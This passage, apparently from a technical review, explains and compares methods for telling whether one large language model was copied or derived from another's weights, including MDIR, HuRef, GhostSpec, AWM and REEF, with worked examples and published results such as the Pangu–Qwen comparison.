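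Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge the problem with AdamW, but argue that its path probably still mostly follows the gradient, and that MDIR gives very strong matches even for models trained with it on trillions of further tokens. This defence is reasonable, but because it is empirical, we cannot tell from the theory alone how long the trace lasts.

Reordering the coordinates remains a symmetry despite all these complications. Adam applies the same rule to every weight, so it works the same way whatever order the coordinates are in, and whether or not some have their signs flipped. The trainable weights after normalization also allow reordering, because each one can move with its coordinate. There are far fewer possible reorderings than rotations, but they are enough for an exact test.

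### From two embedding tables to a p-value

MDIR starts with the tokens that both vocabularies contain. Let $E$ and $E'$ be the two models' embedding tables for those tokens, each with $n$ columns. The first step finds the orthogonal matrix $X$ that brings one table as close as possible to the other:

$$\min_X\|E'-EX^{\top}\|^2=\|E'\|^2+\|E\|^2-2\max_X\mathrm{Tr}(E'^{\top}EX^{\top})$$

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and the trace, $\mathrm{Tr}$, is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. Only the last term depends on $X$. To maximize it, write $E'^{\top}E=ASB^{\top}$, the singular value decomposition, in which $A$ and $B$ are orthogonal and $S$ is diagonal with no negative entries. Then

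$$\mathrm{Tr}(ASB^{\top}X^{\top})=\mathrm{Tr}(S\,B^{\top}X^{\top}A)$$

The matrix $B^{\top}X^{\top}A$ is orthogonal, so none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1. The trace is largest when they all equal 1, which happens at $X=AB^{\top}$. The matrix $AB^{\top}$ is the orthogonal factor of the polar decomposition of $E'^{\top}E$, and Zhang and Goldstein write it as $\tilde U$.

Any two tables have a best rotation, so finding one proves nothing. What matters is whether it pairs the coordinates off one to one. A permutation matrix $P$ describes such a pairing, with a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. MDIR searches for the pairing that agrees best with $\tilde U$ and takes their agreement as the score:

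$$c=\max_P\mathrm{Tr}(P\tilde U^{\top})$$

Two identical tables score $n$. A copied model whose coordinates nobody has reordered should have a high score, with each coordinate paired with itself.

To judge a score, Zhang and Goldstein assume that $\tilde U$ would be a completely random orthogonal matrix if the models were independent. With $n=896$, a typical entry of such a matrix is about $1/\sqrt{896}$, or 0.03, in size. The trace adds up 896 of these entries with random signs, so its absolute value is usually around 1. For a single pairing chosen in advance, the probability of a score of at least $c$ is roughly $e^{-c^2/2}$. Zhang and Goldstein prove that this estimate is correct to leading order for scores up to $n/2$, and that higher scores are even less likely than the formula gives.

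But the method picks the best of all $n!$ possible pairings, so the calculation has to allow for that many attempts. Multiplying the probability by $n!$ and taking natural logarithms gives

$$\log p\le\log(n!)-\frac{c^2}{2}$$

For $n=896$, $\log(n!)$ is about 5,199. The bound falls below $p=1$ only when $c^2/2$ exceeds 5,199, which requires a score of about 102. A score of 94.5 gives $c^2/2=4{,}465$, so it is not significant. A score of 325.9 gives $c^2/2=53{,}105$ and a bound on $\log p$ of −47,906, which corresponds to a p-value of about $10^{-20{,}805}$. Zhang and Goldstein report $10^{-20{,}806}$, and the difference is due to rounding of the score.

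The choice of significance cut-off hardly matters. A score of 102.2 already gives a p-value of about $10^{-10}$, so few pairs of models will pass a lenient cut-off but fail a very strict one.

### A new vocabulary and four small models

The scores of 94.5 and 325.9 come from an experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B. Zhang and Goldstein deleted the model's embeddings and replaced its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, with one from another family of models. They set all the new embeddings to zero, kept the other weights, and trained the whole model on about 12 billion tokens of web text. They periodically compared the new embeddings with the deleted ones during training.

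| Tokens of further training (billions) | Score | p-value | Coordinates paired correctly, out of 896 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 94.5 | not significant | 110 |
| 3.28 | 179.6 | $10^{-4{,}750}$ | 828 |
| 4.82 | 254.6 | $10^{-11{,}813}$ | 896 |
| 8.19 | 316.8 | $10^{-19{,}533}$ | 896 |
| 12.05 | 325.9 | $10^{-20{,}806}$ | 896 |

The new embeddings started at zero, so they could not have kept any trace of the old ones. They must have acquired their coordinates from the rest of the model, whose layers still read each kind of information from the same place as before. Someone who copies a model and replaces its vocabulary will therefore tend to recreate the original's coordinates just by training the model until it works again. The anonymous claim that the Pangu team changed its vocabulary is thus less of a problem for the MDIR result than it might seem.

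The first row of the table is stronger evidence than its p-value suggests. MDIR found 110 coordinates paired with themselves, whereas a random pairing would average one. The probability of getting at least 110 by chance is no more than $1/110!$, or about $10^{-178}$. MDIR's p-value doesn't reflect this because it allows for every possible reordering of the coordinates. An investigator who first checks whether the coordinates are still in their original order can detect a copy much earlier, although a copier could defeat that check by shuffling them.

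The experiment provides little evidence about very long training. It used twelve billion tokens, less than a thousandth of what Huawei reported for Pangu. The score levelled off near the end, but Zhang and Goldstein were by then reducing the size of the training steps towards zero, so it would have levelled off anyway.

In a second experiment, they trained four models with 291 million weights each from scratch. For each of two random seeds, the numbers that determine the starting weights, they trained one model on general web text and another on mathematical text. Of the six possible pairs, two shared a seed and two shared a dataset. Only the pairs that shared a seed matched, even though their models had learned from different text. The pairs that shared a dataset showed some similar patterns in their attention matrices, but no significant match. SeedPrints, another method from about the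 same time, searches for traces of the seed in a model's activations.

This experiment supports the symmetry argument more directly than any comparison of a model with its fine-tuned version, because the models shared only their random starting weights. However, it used only two seeds and models far smaller than commercial ones.

A match can also have an innocent explanation. Two teams that use the same software, matrix sizes and seed will start from identical weights, and MDIR would link their models even though neither team took anything from the other. This explanation seems unlikely for Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, whose vocabularies and architectures differ. In other disputes, an accused developer could help show whether this had happened by disclosing the seed and the code that generated the starting weights.

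### Exact p-values from shuffled copies

Zhu and colleagues base their main test on reordering hidden units instead of on rotation, which lets them calculate exact p-values even for models trained with Adam. The test needs two assumptions about one of the two models. Its random starting weights must be equally likely under any ordering of the hidden units, and shuffling the units before training must have the same effect as shuffling them afterwards. Both usually hold. A developer would have to do something unusual to violate the second, such as setting each unit's learning rate by its position.

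Under these assumptions, the order of the units in the finished model is random, so training was just as likely to produce any shuffled version as the real one. Zhu and colleagues can therefore generate any number of shuffled versions without training them. They measure how close the suspect's weights are to the real model's, then to each shuffled version's. The real model's rank in closeness gives the p-value, which can be as low as 0.01 with 99 shuffled versions.

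This removes the need for a comparison group of other models, which was one of the main weaknesses of HonestAGI's analysis. Similarities from a shared design or similar training data affect the real model and its shuffled versions equally, so they cannot make the real one stand out. The p-value is also valid whatever the suspect's developer did, so the owner of a model only has to know how their own model was made.

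Generating enough shuffled versions for a very small p-value would take too long, so Zhu and colleagues also have a faster variant. It pairs each hidden unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then measures how closely the pairing follows the original order. For independent models, every pairing is equally likely. The test computes a p-value for each layer and combines them.

The 21 models compared all share Llama-7B's design and descend from six separate random starts. The faster test gave all 69 related pairs negligible p-values. Those for Llama 2 and its derivatives were below $2.2\times10^{-308}$, roughly the smallest number standard computer arithmetic can represent accurately. One derivative, the mathematics model Llemma, had trained on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2's own training, which is 37.5 per cent of the number used to train Llama 2. In the same test, four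 independently trained models had p-values between 0.16 and 0.60 against Llama 2.

The test also showed that Miqu, the leaked Mistral model, comes from the same starting weights as Llama 2-70B. Two other models with the same architecture, Llama 3.1-70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B, had p-values above 0.5.

Comparing the models' predictions was much less effective. The predictions of CodeLlama, which Meta made from Llama 2, were less similar to Llama 2's than those of two independent models were. Even the plain distance between weights, which earlier researchers had found unreliable, separated every related pair from the independent ones when Zhu and colleagues compared it with the distances to shuffled versions.

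They also ran a control that resembles the second MDIR experiment but with larger models. They trained two models with 7 billion weights each on the same data, with different starting weights and data order, and compared them at four points up to 18 billion tokens. Four of the five comparisons should produce p-values, which gives sixteen p-values across the four points. These ranged from 0.027 to 0.93. Only one was below 0.05, about what chance would produce, so training on the same data did not make the two independent models look related.

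### A test for models whose units may be out of order

A copier can easily defeat the exact test by shuffling the hidden units after training. The test would then give a large p-value and fail to detect the copy, though the shuffling would not cause false positives. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a second test that requires no assumptions about training.

The test uses the gated feed-forward blocks found in many recent models. Each hidden unit computes two numbers, one from the gate matrix and one from the expanding matrix, and multiplies them. A copier who moves a unit has to move its weights in both matrices together, or the model will stop working. The test runs both models on the same text and pairs up their units twice, first by the gate activations and then by the outputs of the expanding matrix. If the second model is a copy, the two pairings should agree, whatever order its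 units are in.

There is no proof that the result is a true p-value. Independent models might learn some units that resemble each other in both halves, which would make the pairings agree more often than chance predicts. In practice this did not seem to matter. The results for the 141 independent pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be, while every related pair gave a result at or below $2.2\times10^{-308}$.

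To imitate a determined copier, Zhu and colleagues replaced the feed-forward blocks of Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, one at a time. Each replacement was twice as wide as the original, started from random weights and learned to reproduce the original block's output. The test still linked all 32 replaced blocks to Llama 2. This makes a copy hard to hide, but it also makes the result harder to interpret, because the new blocks had inherited no weights and the test must have detected what they had learned to compute. The test might therefore also link a model trained from scratch to imitate another one layer by layer to the model it imitates, although the two would count as independent under Zhu and colleagues' definition. Ordinary distillation, which copies only the final answers, gives the student much less information about the teacher's individual units.

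The second test can also compare models with different architectures and locate the shared parts. When Meta pruned Llama 3.1-8B to make Llama 3.2-3B, it reduced the hidden units in each feed-forward block from 14,336 to 8,192. The test showed that the surviving units in the first block came from throughout the original block, not just its beginning.

### What an extremely small p-value means

Zhang and Goldstein say that values such as $10^{-20{,}806}$ are accurate and not a numerical artifact. The arithmetic is right, but the values depend on the assumption that $\tilde U$ is completely random for independent models. They prove this assumption for the case where one of the two embedding tables consists of untrained, normally distributed random numbers. The same proof would cover a trained table if the optimizer and the architecture preserved rotational symmetry exactly, but AdamW does not.

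Training can produce structure that unrelated models share. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) studied the product of the matrices that lead into and out of a block. In trained models with the usual design, this product always develops a strong component along the identity matrix. A test based on that component alone had an AUC of 0.417, slightly worse than guessing. Subtracting it reduced the average similarity between independent small language models from 0.027 to 0.0015. Something similar might happen in embeddings, for example if AdamW gave a few coordinates unusually large values in every model. But each coordinate adds at most 1 to an MDIR score, so a few could push a borderline score over the threshold but could not raise a score from 100 to 300.

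A more cautious calculation uses only the order of the coordinates, which is random for independent models even under AdamW. The probability that all 896 coordinates pair with themselves by chance is $1/896!$, or about $10^{-2{,}258}$, which is already small enough to rule out coincidence. MDIR's figure is about 18,500 orders of magnitude smaller, but that difference depends on the assumption about rotations.

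At this point, an error is more likely to come from outside the calculation. Someone might have compared the wrong files, made a programming mistake or overlooked a shared seed. The chance of any of these is small, but it is far greater than $10^{-2{,}258}$. An independent replication would reduce that chance, but a smaller p-value would not.

The exponent is also a poor measure of how similar two models are, because it grows roughly with the square of their width. A score of 325.9 out of a possible 896 is 36 per cent. In a model as wide as Qwen2.5-14B, with $n=5120$, the same percentage would give a p-value of about $10^{-736{,}000}$. Scores are easier to compare between models as percentages of the maximum.

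Thakur and Khoury avoid such numbers by comparing a suspect with real models of known independent origin. With seven controls, the lowest possible p-value is 0.125, and models from the same root count as one control. This approach depends less on theory, but there are too few independently trained models for it to provide strong evidence. Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA instead reports one of eight verdicts with an estimated probability, and can leave a case undecided.

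Even a perfectly reliable p-value could only justify rejecting the hypothesis that two models started independently. Neither MDIR nor the tests by Zhu and colleagues can show which model was copied from the other, or whether both came from a third. Zhang and Goldstein add that MDIR cannot yet determine which two of three related models are closest.

A small p-value also doesn't show whether a developer had permission to reuse a model. MDIR gives a p-value of $10^{-6{,}918}$ for Llama 3.1-8B and Llama 3.2-1B, both made by Meta, and $10^{-361{,}049}$ for Qwen1.5-1.8B and the mixture of experts that Alibaba upcycled from it. Undocumented reuse is also common. Bin Adil and Aamir report that more than 60 per cent of the models on Hugging Face do not name a parent, though some of those models have none, and many developers may simply not have bothered to fill in the field. Zhang and Goldstein write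 that they did not design MDIR to make direct accusations, and that anyone who acts on its findings should consider the legal and ethical context.

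## Experiments that compare weights directly

The symmetry argument does not show how much further training a copied model can undergo before its weights stop resembling the original's. Several teams have measured this on public models of known ancestry. They also wanted to recognize copies whose weights someone has deliberately rearranged, which partly conflicts with the first aim.

### The direction of the weights

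Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *HuRef*, started this line of research with a simple measurement. They write out all of a model's weights as one very long vector $V$ and calculate the cosine similarity of two models' vectors:

$$\cos(V_A,V_B)=\frac{\langle V_A,V_B\rangle}{\|V_A\|\,\|V_B\|}$$

A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Two vectors of billions of unrelated random numbers are almost exactly at right angles.

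*Human-Readable Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, an early version of the paper, compared Meta's LLaMA-7B with ten models that other teams had developed from it. All ten scored between 0.996 and 0.9998, including two whose developers had continued LLaMA-7B's pretraining in Chinese. Four independent models of the same size, including Meta's own Llama 2-7B, scored between 0.010 and 0.015.

To see when the direction settles, the HuRef team trained a model with 350 million weights and compared versions saved 50,000 steps apart. The similarity was 0.56 between steps 10,000 and 60,000, 0.85 over the next interval, and 0.94 between steps 310,000 and 360,000, so the direction was still changing at the end. Fine-tuned models probably stay much closer to their base models because fine-tuning is short and changes the weights only a little at each step.

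Zeng and colleagues also tested whether a copier could change the direction by training. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B with an extra penalty on its similarity to the original. When the similarity had fallen to 0.97, the model's average score on eight standard tests had dropped from 62.5 to 40.3. At 0.87, the score was 33.4, close to guessing. They concluded that a model can hardly change its direction without losing its abilities. That conclusion is too strong, because they tried only one rather crude way of changing the direction, and another way does no damage.

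### Rotations that change every weight

Cosine similarity compares each number in one model with the number in the same position in the other. A copier can therefore defeat it with the harmless shuffles and rotations described earlier. Suppose the query and key matrices of a tiny attention head are

$$W_Q=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_K=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\-1&5\end{pmatrix}$$

and the copier multiplies both by $R=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$, a rotation by 90 degrees. They become

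$$W_QR=\begin{pmatrix}1&-2\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_KR=\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

All eight numbers have changed, and the cosine similarity between the old and new version of each matrix is exactly 0, as if they were unrelated. But the product of the two matrices is the same as before:

$$W_QW_K^{\top}=(W_QR)(W_KR)^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}5&3\\3&5\end{pmatrix}$$

HuRef therefore compares products in which any such change cancels out. It uses three for each layer:

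$$M_a=\hat XW_QW_K^{\top}\hat X^{\top},\quad M_b=\hat XW_VW_O\hat X^{\top},\quad M_f=\hat XW_1W_2\hat X^{\top}$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the expanding and shrinking matrices of the feed-forward block, and $\hat X$ holds the embeddings of 4,096 tokens. Reordering the coordinates of the running vector changes the embeddings and the weight matrices in opposite ways, so the products stay the same. The HuRef team chose the rarest tokens in a large text corpus because later training should alter their embeddings the least. They then computed the cosine similarity of these products, using only the last two layers.

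The products identified the right base model, out of 18 candidates, for all 51 derived models tested. Among 28 independent models, similarity averaged 0.004. However, OPT-6.7B and OPT-30B, which Meta trained separately, scored 0.46, and GPT2-Large scored 0.18 against Cerebras-GPT-1.3B. This is probably because each entry of $M_a$ roughly measures how much one token attends to another, and separately trained models can learn similar relations between tokens.

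### Singular values and the alignment of layers

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost in the Transformer*, removed the need for tokens. Their method, GhostSpec, uses two products from each layer, $W_QW_K^{\top}$ and $W_VW_O$, and reduces each to its singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches space along its main directions. The product in the example has singular values of 8 and 2. If someone also rotates the running vector by 45 degrees, the product becomes

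$$\begin{pmatrix}8&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

and its singular values are still 8 and 2.

A rotation would also preserve the singular values of $W_Q$ by itself, but a copier can stretch the weights too. Doubling the first column of $W_Q$ and halving the first column of $W_K$ changes the singular values of both matrices but leaves their product unchanged. When Wang and colleagues disguised a copy of Llama 2's chat model with changes like this, a version of GhostSpec that used single matrices gave it a similarity of only 0.26. The version that used the products gave it 0.976, the highest possible score.

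They expected the large singular values to survive training because earlier research had found that fine-tuning mostly affects the small ones. Chen and colleagues cite similar findings that two common kinds of fine-tuning tend to add or change directions other than the main ones.

GhostSpec first decides how many singular values to compare. It divides each singular value $s_j$ by their sum to get a share $p_j$, then calculates an effective rank:

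$$r=\exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j\log p_j\Big)$$

For singular values of 8 and 2, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and the effective rank is 1.65 rather than 2 because the larger value makes up most of the total. To compare two layers, GhostSpec takes the lower of their effective ranks and keeps up to that many of the largest singular values from each layer. It then rescales each set to run from 0 to 1 and computes the mean squared difference between them.

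GhostSpec needs one more step to compare models of different depth. It calculates the distance between every layer of one model and every layer of the other, then matches each layer of the shorter model to a layer of the longer one, keeping the layers in order. Each layer it skips between two matches adds a penalty of 0.002. For example, suppose someone cut one layer out of a three-layer model, and the distances are as follows.

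| | Original layer 1 | Original layer 2 | Original layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Copy's layer 1** | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| **Copy's layer 2** | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

Matching the copy's layers to layers 1 and 2 costs 0.006, and matching them to layers 2 and 3 costs 0.007. Matching them to layers 1 and 3 costs only 0.004, including the penalty for skipping layer 2, so GhostSpec picks that. The average distance between the matched layers is then $d=0.001$, and the formula

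$$\mathrm{Sim}=1-\frac{1}{1+e^{-1000(d-0.00371)}}$$

turns it into a similarity of 0.94. Wang and colleagues call two models related if they score above 0.85, which corresponds to an average distance below about 0.002.

The experiment covered 55 pairs built around Llama 2-7B and Mistral-7B, and the published accuracy corresponds to one error. Vicuna, a fine-tuned Llama 2, scored 0.976. Copies of Llama 2 that were retrained after 50 and 70 per cent of their weights had been removed scored 0.973 and 0.965. Most of the independent models listed scored below 0.06, but OPT-6.7B scored 0.50 against Llama 2.

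The steep formula exaggerates the separation between related and unrelated models. Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, a heavily pruned descendant of Llama 2, scored 0.89, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.0016 from Llama 2, compared with about 0.0037 for the unrelated OPT. Wang and colleagues also chose the cut-off that worked best on these same 55 pairs, although it also worked on twelve new pairs, with models of about 3 billion and 32 billion weights.

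They also applied GhostSpec to Pangu Pro MoE. Of the models they compared it with, it was most similar to Qwen2.5-14B and a fine-tuned version of that model, and it showed almost no similarity to Yi-1.5-9B or Llama 2-13B. This finding, from a different team using a different method, supports the MDIR result. Wang and colleagues still rightly ask for further evidence, because similar singular values are weaker evidence than thousands of matching coordinates.

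### Putting the coordinates back in order

Boyi Zeng, the first author of HuRef, later helped develop *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which undoes a disguise before comparing weights. The method relies on the normalization step, which in practice only lets a copier reorder the running vector's coordinates, flip their signs and rescale them all by the same factor.

Like MDIR, AWM starts with the embeddings of the tokens that both models share. It computes the cosine similarity between every coordinate of one model and every coordinate of the other, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total absolute similarity. The signs of the paired similarities show which coordinates have been flipped. AWM then reorders the rows of one model's query and key matrices to match the other's.

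A copier might also have rotated the inside of each attention head, so AWM doesn't compare the reordered matrices directly. It compares tables of the products between their rows, $K=WW^{\top}$. In the example above, this table is

$$W_QW_Q^{\top}=(W_QR)(W_QR)^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}5&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

both before and after the rotation. The measure is called centred kernel alignment, or CKA:

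$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\langle\bar K_A,\bar K_B\rangle}{\|\bar K_A\|\,\|\bar K_B\|}$$

The bars mean that the average of each row and column has been subtracted, so CKA is a cosine similarity between two centred tables. AWM uses a version of CKA that corrects its tendency to overstate the similarity of unrelated tables. It averages the results over the query and key matrices of all layers, which takes about 30 seconds on one graphics card.

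With AWM, eight models derived from Llama 2-7B scored between 96.8 and 99.99 per cent, while eight independent models of the same size scored below 1 per cent. Across 90 independent pairs, the highest score was 1.5 per cent. AWM separated all 60 derived pairs from the independent ones.

### The hardest cases

The 60 derived pairs include some of the most heavily altered models whose ancestry is public. For these, the AWM team report how many standard deviations each pair's score is from the average score of independent pairs. The table gives that number for AWM and HuRef. It also gives the GhostSpec similarity score where Wang and colleagues tested the same or a comparable model.

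| Derived model | Base model | Main change | HuRef | AWM | GhostSpec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llemma | Llama 2-7B | 700 billion more tokens | 8.2 | 250 | 0.953 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 trillion more tokens | 0.3 | 178 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.5 trillion more tokens | 0.6 | 135 | – |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | Llama 2-7B | Pruning | 7.6 | 298 | 0.889 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | Llama 3-8B | Pruning | 0.3 | 12 | – |
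| Qwen1.5-MoE | Qwen-1.8B | Upcycling | 4.0 | 173 | – |
| Camelidae-8x7B | Llama 2-7B | Upcycling | – | – | 0.976 |
| Llama2-7b-func-call-slerp | Llama 2-7B | Merging | – | – | 0.976 |

The result for Qwen2.5-Coder is the best evidence here that weights remain recognizable after very long training. AWM's 135 standard deviations correspond to a similarity of about 38 per cent, compared with at most 1.5 per cent for independent models. Qwen2.5-Math, which was trained on 1 trillion further tokens, had a similarity of about 50 per cent. Similarity seems to fall with more training, but the two models also learned from different data, which may explain part of the difference. Nobody has tested a model with a known history at the 13 to 15 trillion tokens that Huawei reported for Pangu, and we can't safely extrapolate from two results.

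HuRef failed on both of these models, which scored about the same as unrelated ones. HuRef's products withstand rearrangement of the weights better than plain cosine similarity does, but they did worse on the ten pairs with continued pretraining, with an AUC of 0.88 against 0.96. Each product multiplies two weight matrices and two sets of embeddings, so changes to all four probably add up.

AWM came closest to missing a related pair when it compared Llama 3.2-1B with Llama 3.1-8B, the larger model from which it was pruned. Their similarity was only about 3.8 per cent, and an independent pair reached 1.5 per cent, so we might hesitate to accuse anyone of copying on that basis. MDIR found a very strong match between the same two models. Pruning this severe removes many of the coordinates on which AWM relies, and the training that follows alters the rest.

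Upcycled and merged models seem to be easier tests than the table's "main change" column might suggest. Upcycling mainly alters the feed-forward blocks, which GhostSpec and AWM ignore. Camelidae-8x7B reached GhostSpec's maximum score, so its attention products can hardly have changed. Qwen1.5-MoE had a lower similarity, about 49 per cent, probably because it was trained further after upcycling. The merged model combined versions of Llama 2 that were already very similar.

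### Other fingerprints from singular values and eigenvalues

Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, point out another weakness in HuRef. Its products depend on a choice of tokens, and a dishonest accuser could pick tokens that make two unrelated models look similar. SELF uses only the weights. It combines the singular values of $W_QW_K^{\top}$ with the eigenvalues of $W_Q^{\top}W_K$, the factors by which a matrix scales the directions it doesn't turn. In the example, the rotation changes this second product:

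$$\begin{pmatrix}2&6\\0&8\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}8&0\\-6&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Both versions have eigenvalues of 8 and 2. Stretching the weights, as in the attack on single matrices, doesn't change the eigenvalues either. Zhang and colleagues tested SELF on models from the Llama 2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B families and report that it still recognized them after fine-tuning, pruning and quantization. However, a small change to a matrix can move some eigenvalues by much more than the size of the change, while singular values never move by more than that.

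Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, reduce each weight matrix to one number. They calculate the eigenvalues $\lambda_1\le\dots\le\lambda_n$ of $W^{\top}W$, which are the squared singular values of $W$, and estimate how quickly the largest ones thin out:

$$\alpha=1+\frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln(\lambda_{n-i+1}/\lambda_{n-k})},\qquad k=\frac n2$$

For eigenvalues of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the sum is $\ln 4+\ln 2=2.08$ and $\alpha$ is 1.96. Doubling all four eigenvalues leaves $\alpha$ unchanged, because it depends only on their ratios. The similarity of two models depends on whether $\alpha$ rises and falls at the same depths in both, averaged over seven types of matrix. Llama 3.1 and Tulu 3, which another team developed from Llama 3.1, had nearly the same $\alpha$ of about 2.85, while Llama 2's was clearly different.

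The method takes little enough computation to use on large collections, and the team assembled up to 499 models to test it. It is less suitable for accusing someone of copying a model. It compares curves over the layers, so shared trends could distort its results, as they do with the standard-deviation method. The team also use the signature to predict how well a model performs, which suggests that separately trained models of similar quality might have similar signatures. The method also treats each matrix separately, so it withstands rotations but not the stretching that defeated the simplified GhostSpec.

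These teams disagree about which part of the model to measure. Zhang, Liu and their colleagues found that feed-forward matrices separate independent models better than attention matrices. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) uses only the gate matrices of the feed-forward blocks. GhostSpec also worked on feed-forward matrices, with scores above 0.96 for fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and near zero for unrelated models. But Wang and colleagues preferred attention matrices because of upcycling.

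### Recovering the ingredients of a merged model

modelDNA, the tool by Bin Adil and Aamir, makes these comparisons practical for anyone with a laptop. It downloads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that might take up 15 gigabytes. From each large matrix it reads 32 blocks of 16,384 numbers, always from the same positions, so the cosine similarity of two samples is a good estimate for the whole matrices. A heavily quantized copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original, and an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

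Bin Adil and Aamir used modelDNA to test 13 derived models against eight possible base models. It identified the correct base each time, with estimated probabilities of at least 0.94, and none of 107 unrelated pairs exceeded 0.66. The test included Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, which scored at least 0.98 despite its long training. modelDNA found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers, because it can't yet align models of different depth. Three of its four signals also fail if someone shuffles or rotates the weights.

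Its main novelty is estimating what went into a merged model. Most merging methods take a weighted average of the parents' weights, at least approximately. If $x_i$ is the sample from parent $i$ and $y$ the sample from the merged model, then

$$y\approx\sum_i\alpha_ix_i,\qquad\sum_i\alpha_i=1$$

The difficulty is that the parents usually come from the same base model and are almost identical, so an ordinary fit can't tell their contributions apart. Requiring the shares $\alpha_i$ to add up to 1 solves this, because one can then subtract one parent, $x_0$, from everything:

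$$y-x_0\approx\sum_{i\neq0}\alpha_i(x_i-x_0)$$

Suppose the samples from two parents are (11, 10) and (10, 12), which have a cosine similarity of 0.99, and the sample from the merged model is (10.25, 11.5). Subtracting the first parent's sample from the other two leaves (−0.75, 1.5) for the merged model and (−1, 2) for the second parent. The merged model's difference is 0.75 times the second parent's, so the merge is 25 per cent the first parent and 75 per cent the second.

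Bin Adil and Aamir checked the method on merges with published recipes. NeuralPipe-7B-slerp combines two Mistral fine-tunes in proportions that vary from layer to layer. For its attention matrices, the estimated proportions had a correlation of 0.999 with the true ones. Monarch-7B combines three models with shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the estimates were 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291.

Even so, the tool did not certify Monarch-7B as a merge. Combining the parents explained only 22 per cent of what the best single parent left unexplained, and an ordinary fine-tuned model can reach about 25 per cent by chance. The user also has to supply the list of possible parents. When the list included a grandparent but not the true parent, the tool assigned the grandparent a share of 0.44 in a model that was not made by that recipe.

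### Secret weights and distilled students

All these methods need the weights of both models, so they work best on published models. Zhang, Xu and Zheng assume that in a dispute a trusted third party would get temporary access to both sets. The HuRef team suggested that developers of secret models could instead publish a picture of a dog, which a program generates from the products so that related models get similar dogs. In a test, 72 people matched derived models to their base models with 94.7 per cent accuracy. A cryptographic proof would show that the developer had generated the picture honestly. But Zeng and colleagues acknowledge in their conference slides that the program sometimes generates similar dogs for dissimilar models. A developer who wanted to hide a model's origin could also refuse to take part.

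Comparing weights would still not show whether a model had learned from another's answers. The HuRef team trained four small models on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed, and the similarity of their products was 0.02. A student that starts from its own random weights should look just as unrelated to its teacher, however closely it imitates the teacher's answers. If the student started from a third model's weights, these methods would link it to that model, not to the teacher. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore treat distillation as something modelDNA cannot detect.

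## Experiments that compare activations

Heavy pruning changes the shape of a model's matrices, which makes its weights hard to compare with the original's. Comparing activations may still work, because a copy that has kept the original's abilities probably processes the same sentences in much the same way, whatever its size. But an independent model with similar abilities might also process them that way and be mistaken for a copy.

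### How REEF compares two models

Zhang and colleagues, who developed REEF, first trained a classifier to tell true answers from false ones using Llama 2-7B's activations, then applied it to other models. It was right about 80 per cent of the time on fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and about 50 per cent on unrelated models, which is no better than guessing. But the classifier takes vectors of 4,096 numbers, so it can't be used on Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, a pruned copy that produces 2,048 numbers for each token. It would also fail if the coordinates were shuffled.

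REEF avoids both problems by comparing the similarities between sentences within each model, rather than the two models' coordinates. Let $X$ hold the suspect's activations, with one row for each of $m$ sentences, and let $Y$ hold the original's. The tables $K_X=XX^{\top}$ and $K_Y=YY^{\top}$ measure how similar each pair of sentences is in each model. They are both $m \times m$, however many numbers each model uses per sentence. REEF then computes their centred kernel alignment (CKA), the same cosine similarity between centred tables that AWM uses on weights.

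Suppose model A represents three sentences as (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), while model B uses only one number for each: 2, −1 and −1. The averages are already zero, so the two tables are

$$K_A=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2&-2\\-2&2&0\\-2&0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad K_B=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2&-2\\-2&1&1\\-2&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Their CKA is $36/(\sqrt{40}\times 6)=0.95$, because both models set the first sentence apart from the other two. A model C with the values −1, −1 and 2 sets the third sentence apart instead, and its CKA with A is 0.47. Rotating or shuffling a model's coordinates does not change its table, and rescaling them multiplies the whole table by a constant, which cancels out in the CKA.

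### Fine-tuned, pruned and merged copies

The REEF team used 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, and compared the activations at layer 18. Models derived from Llama 2-7B had an average score of 0.997 at that layer, and unrelated models such as Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5-7B averaged 0.22. The scores stayed high after every kind of alteration the team tried:

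| Alteration | Model | REEF score |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on 500 billion tokens | CodeLlama-7B | 0.995 |
| Further training on 700 billion tokens | Llemma-7B | 0.996 |
| Pruning and retraining | Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | 0.968 |
| Merging the weights of three models | EvoLLM-JP-7B, against each parent | 0.937 to 0.964 |
| Shuffling the coordinates | Llama 2-7B | 1.000 |

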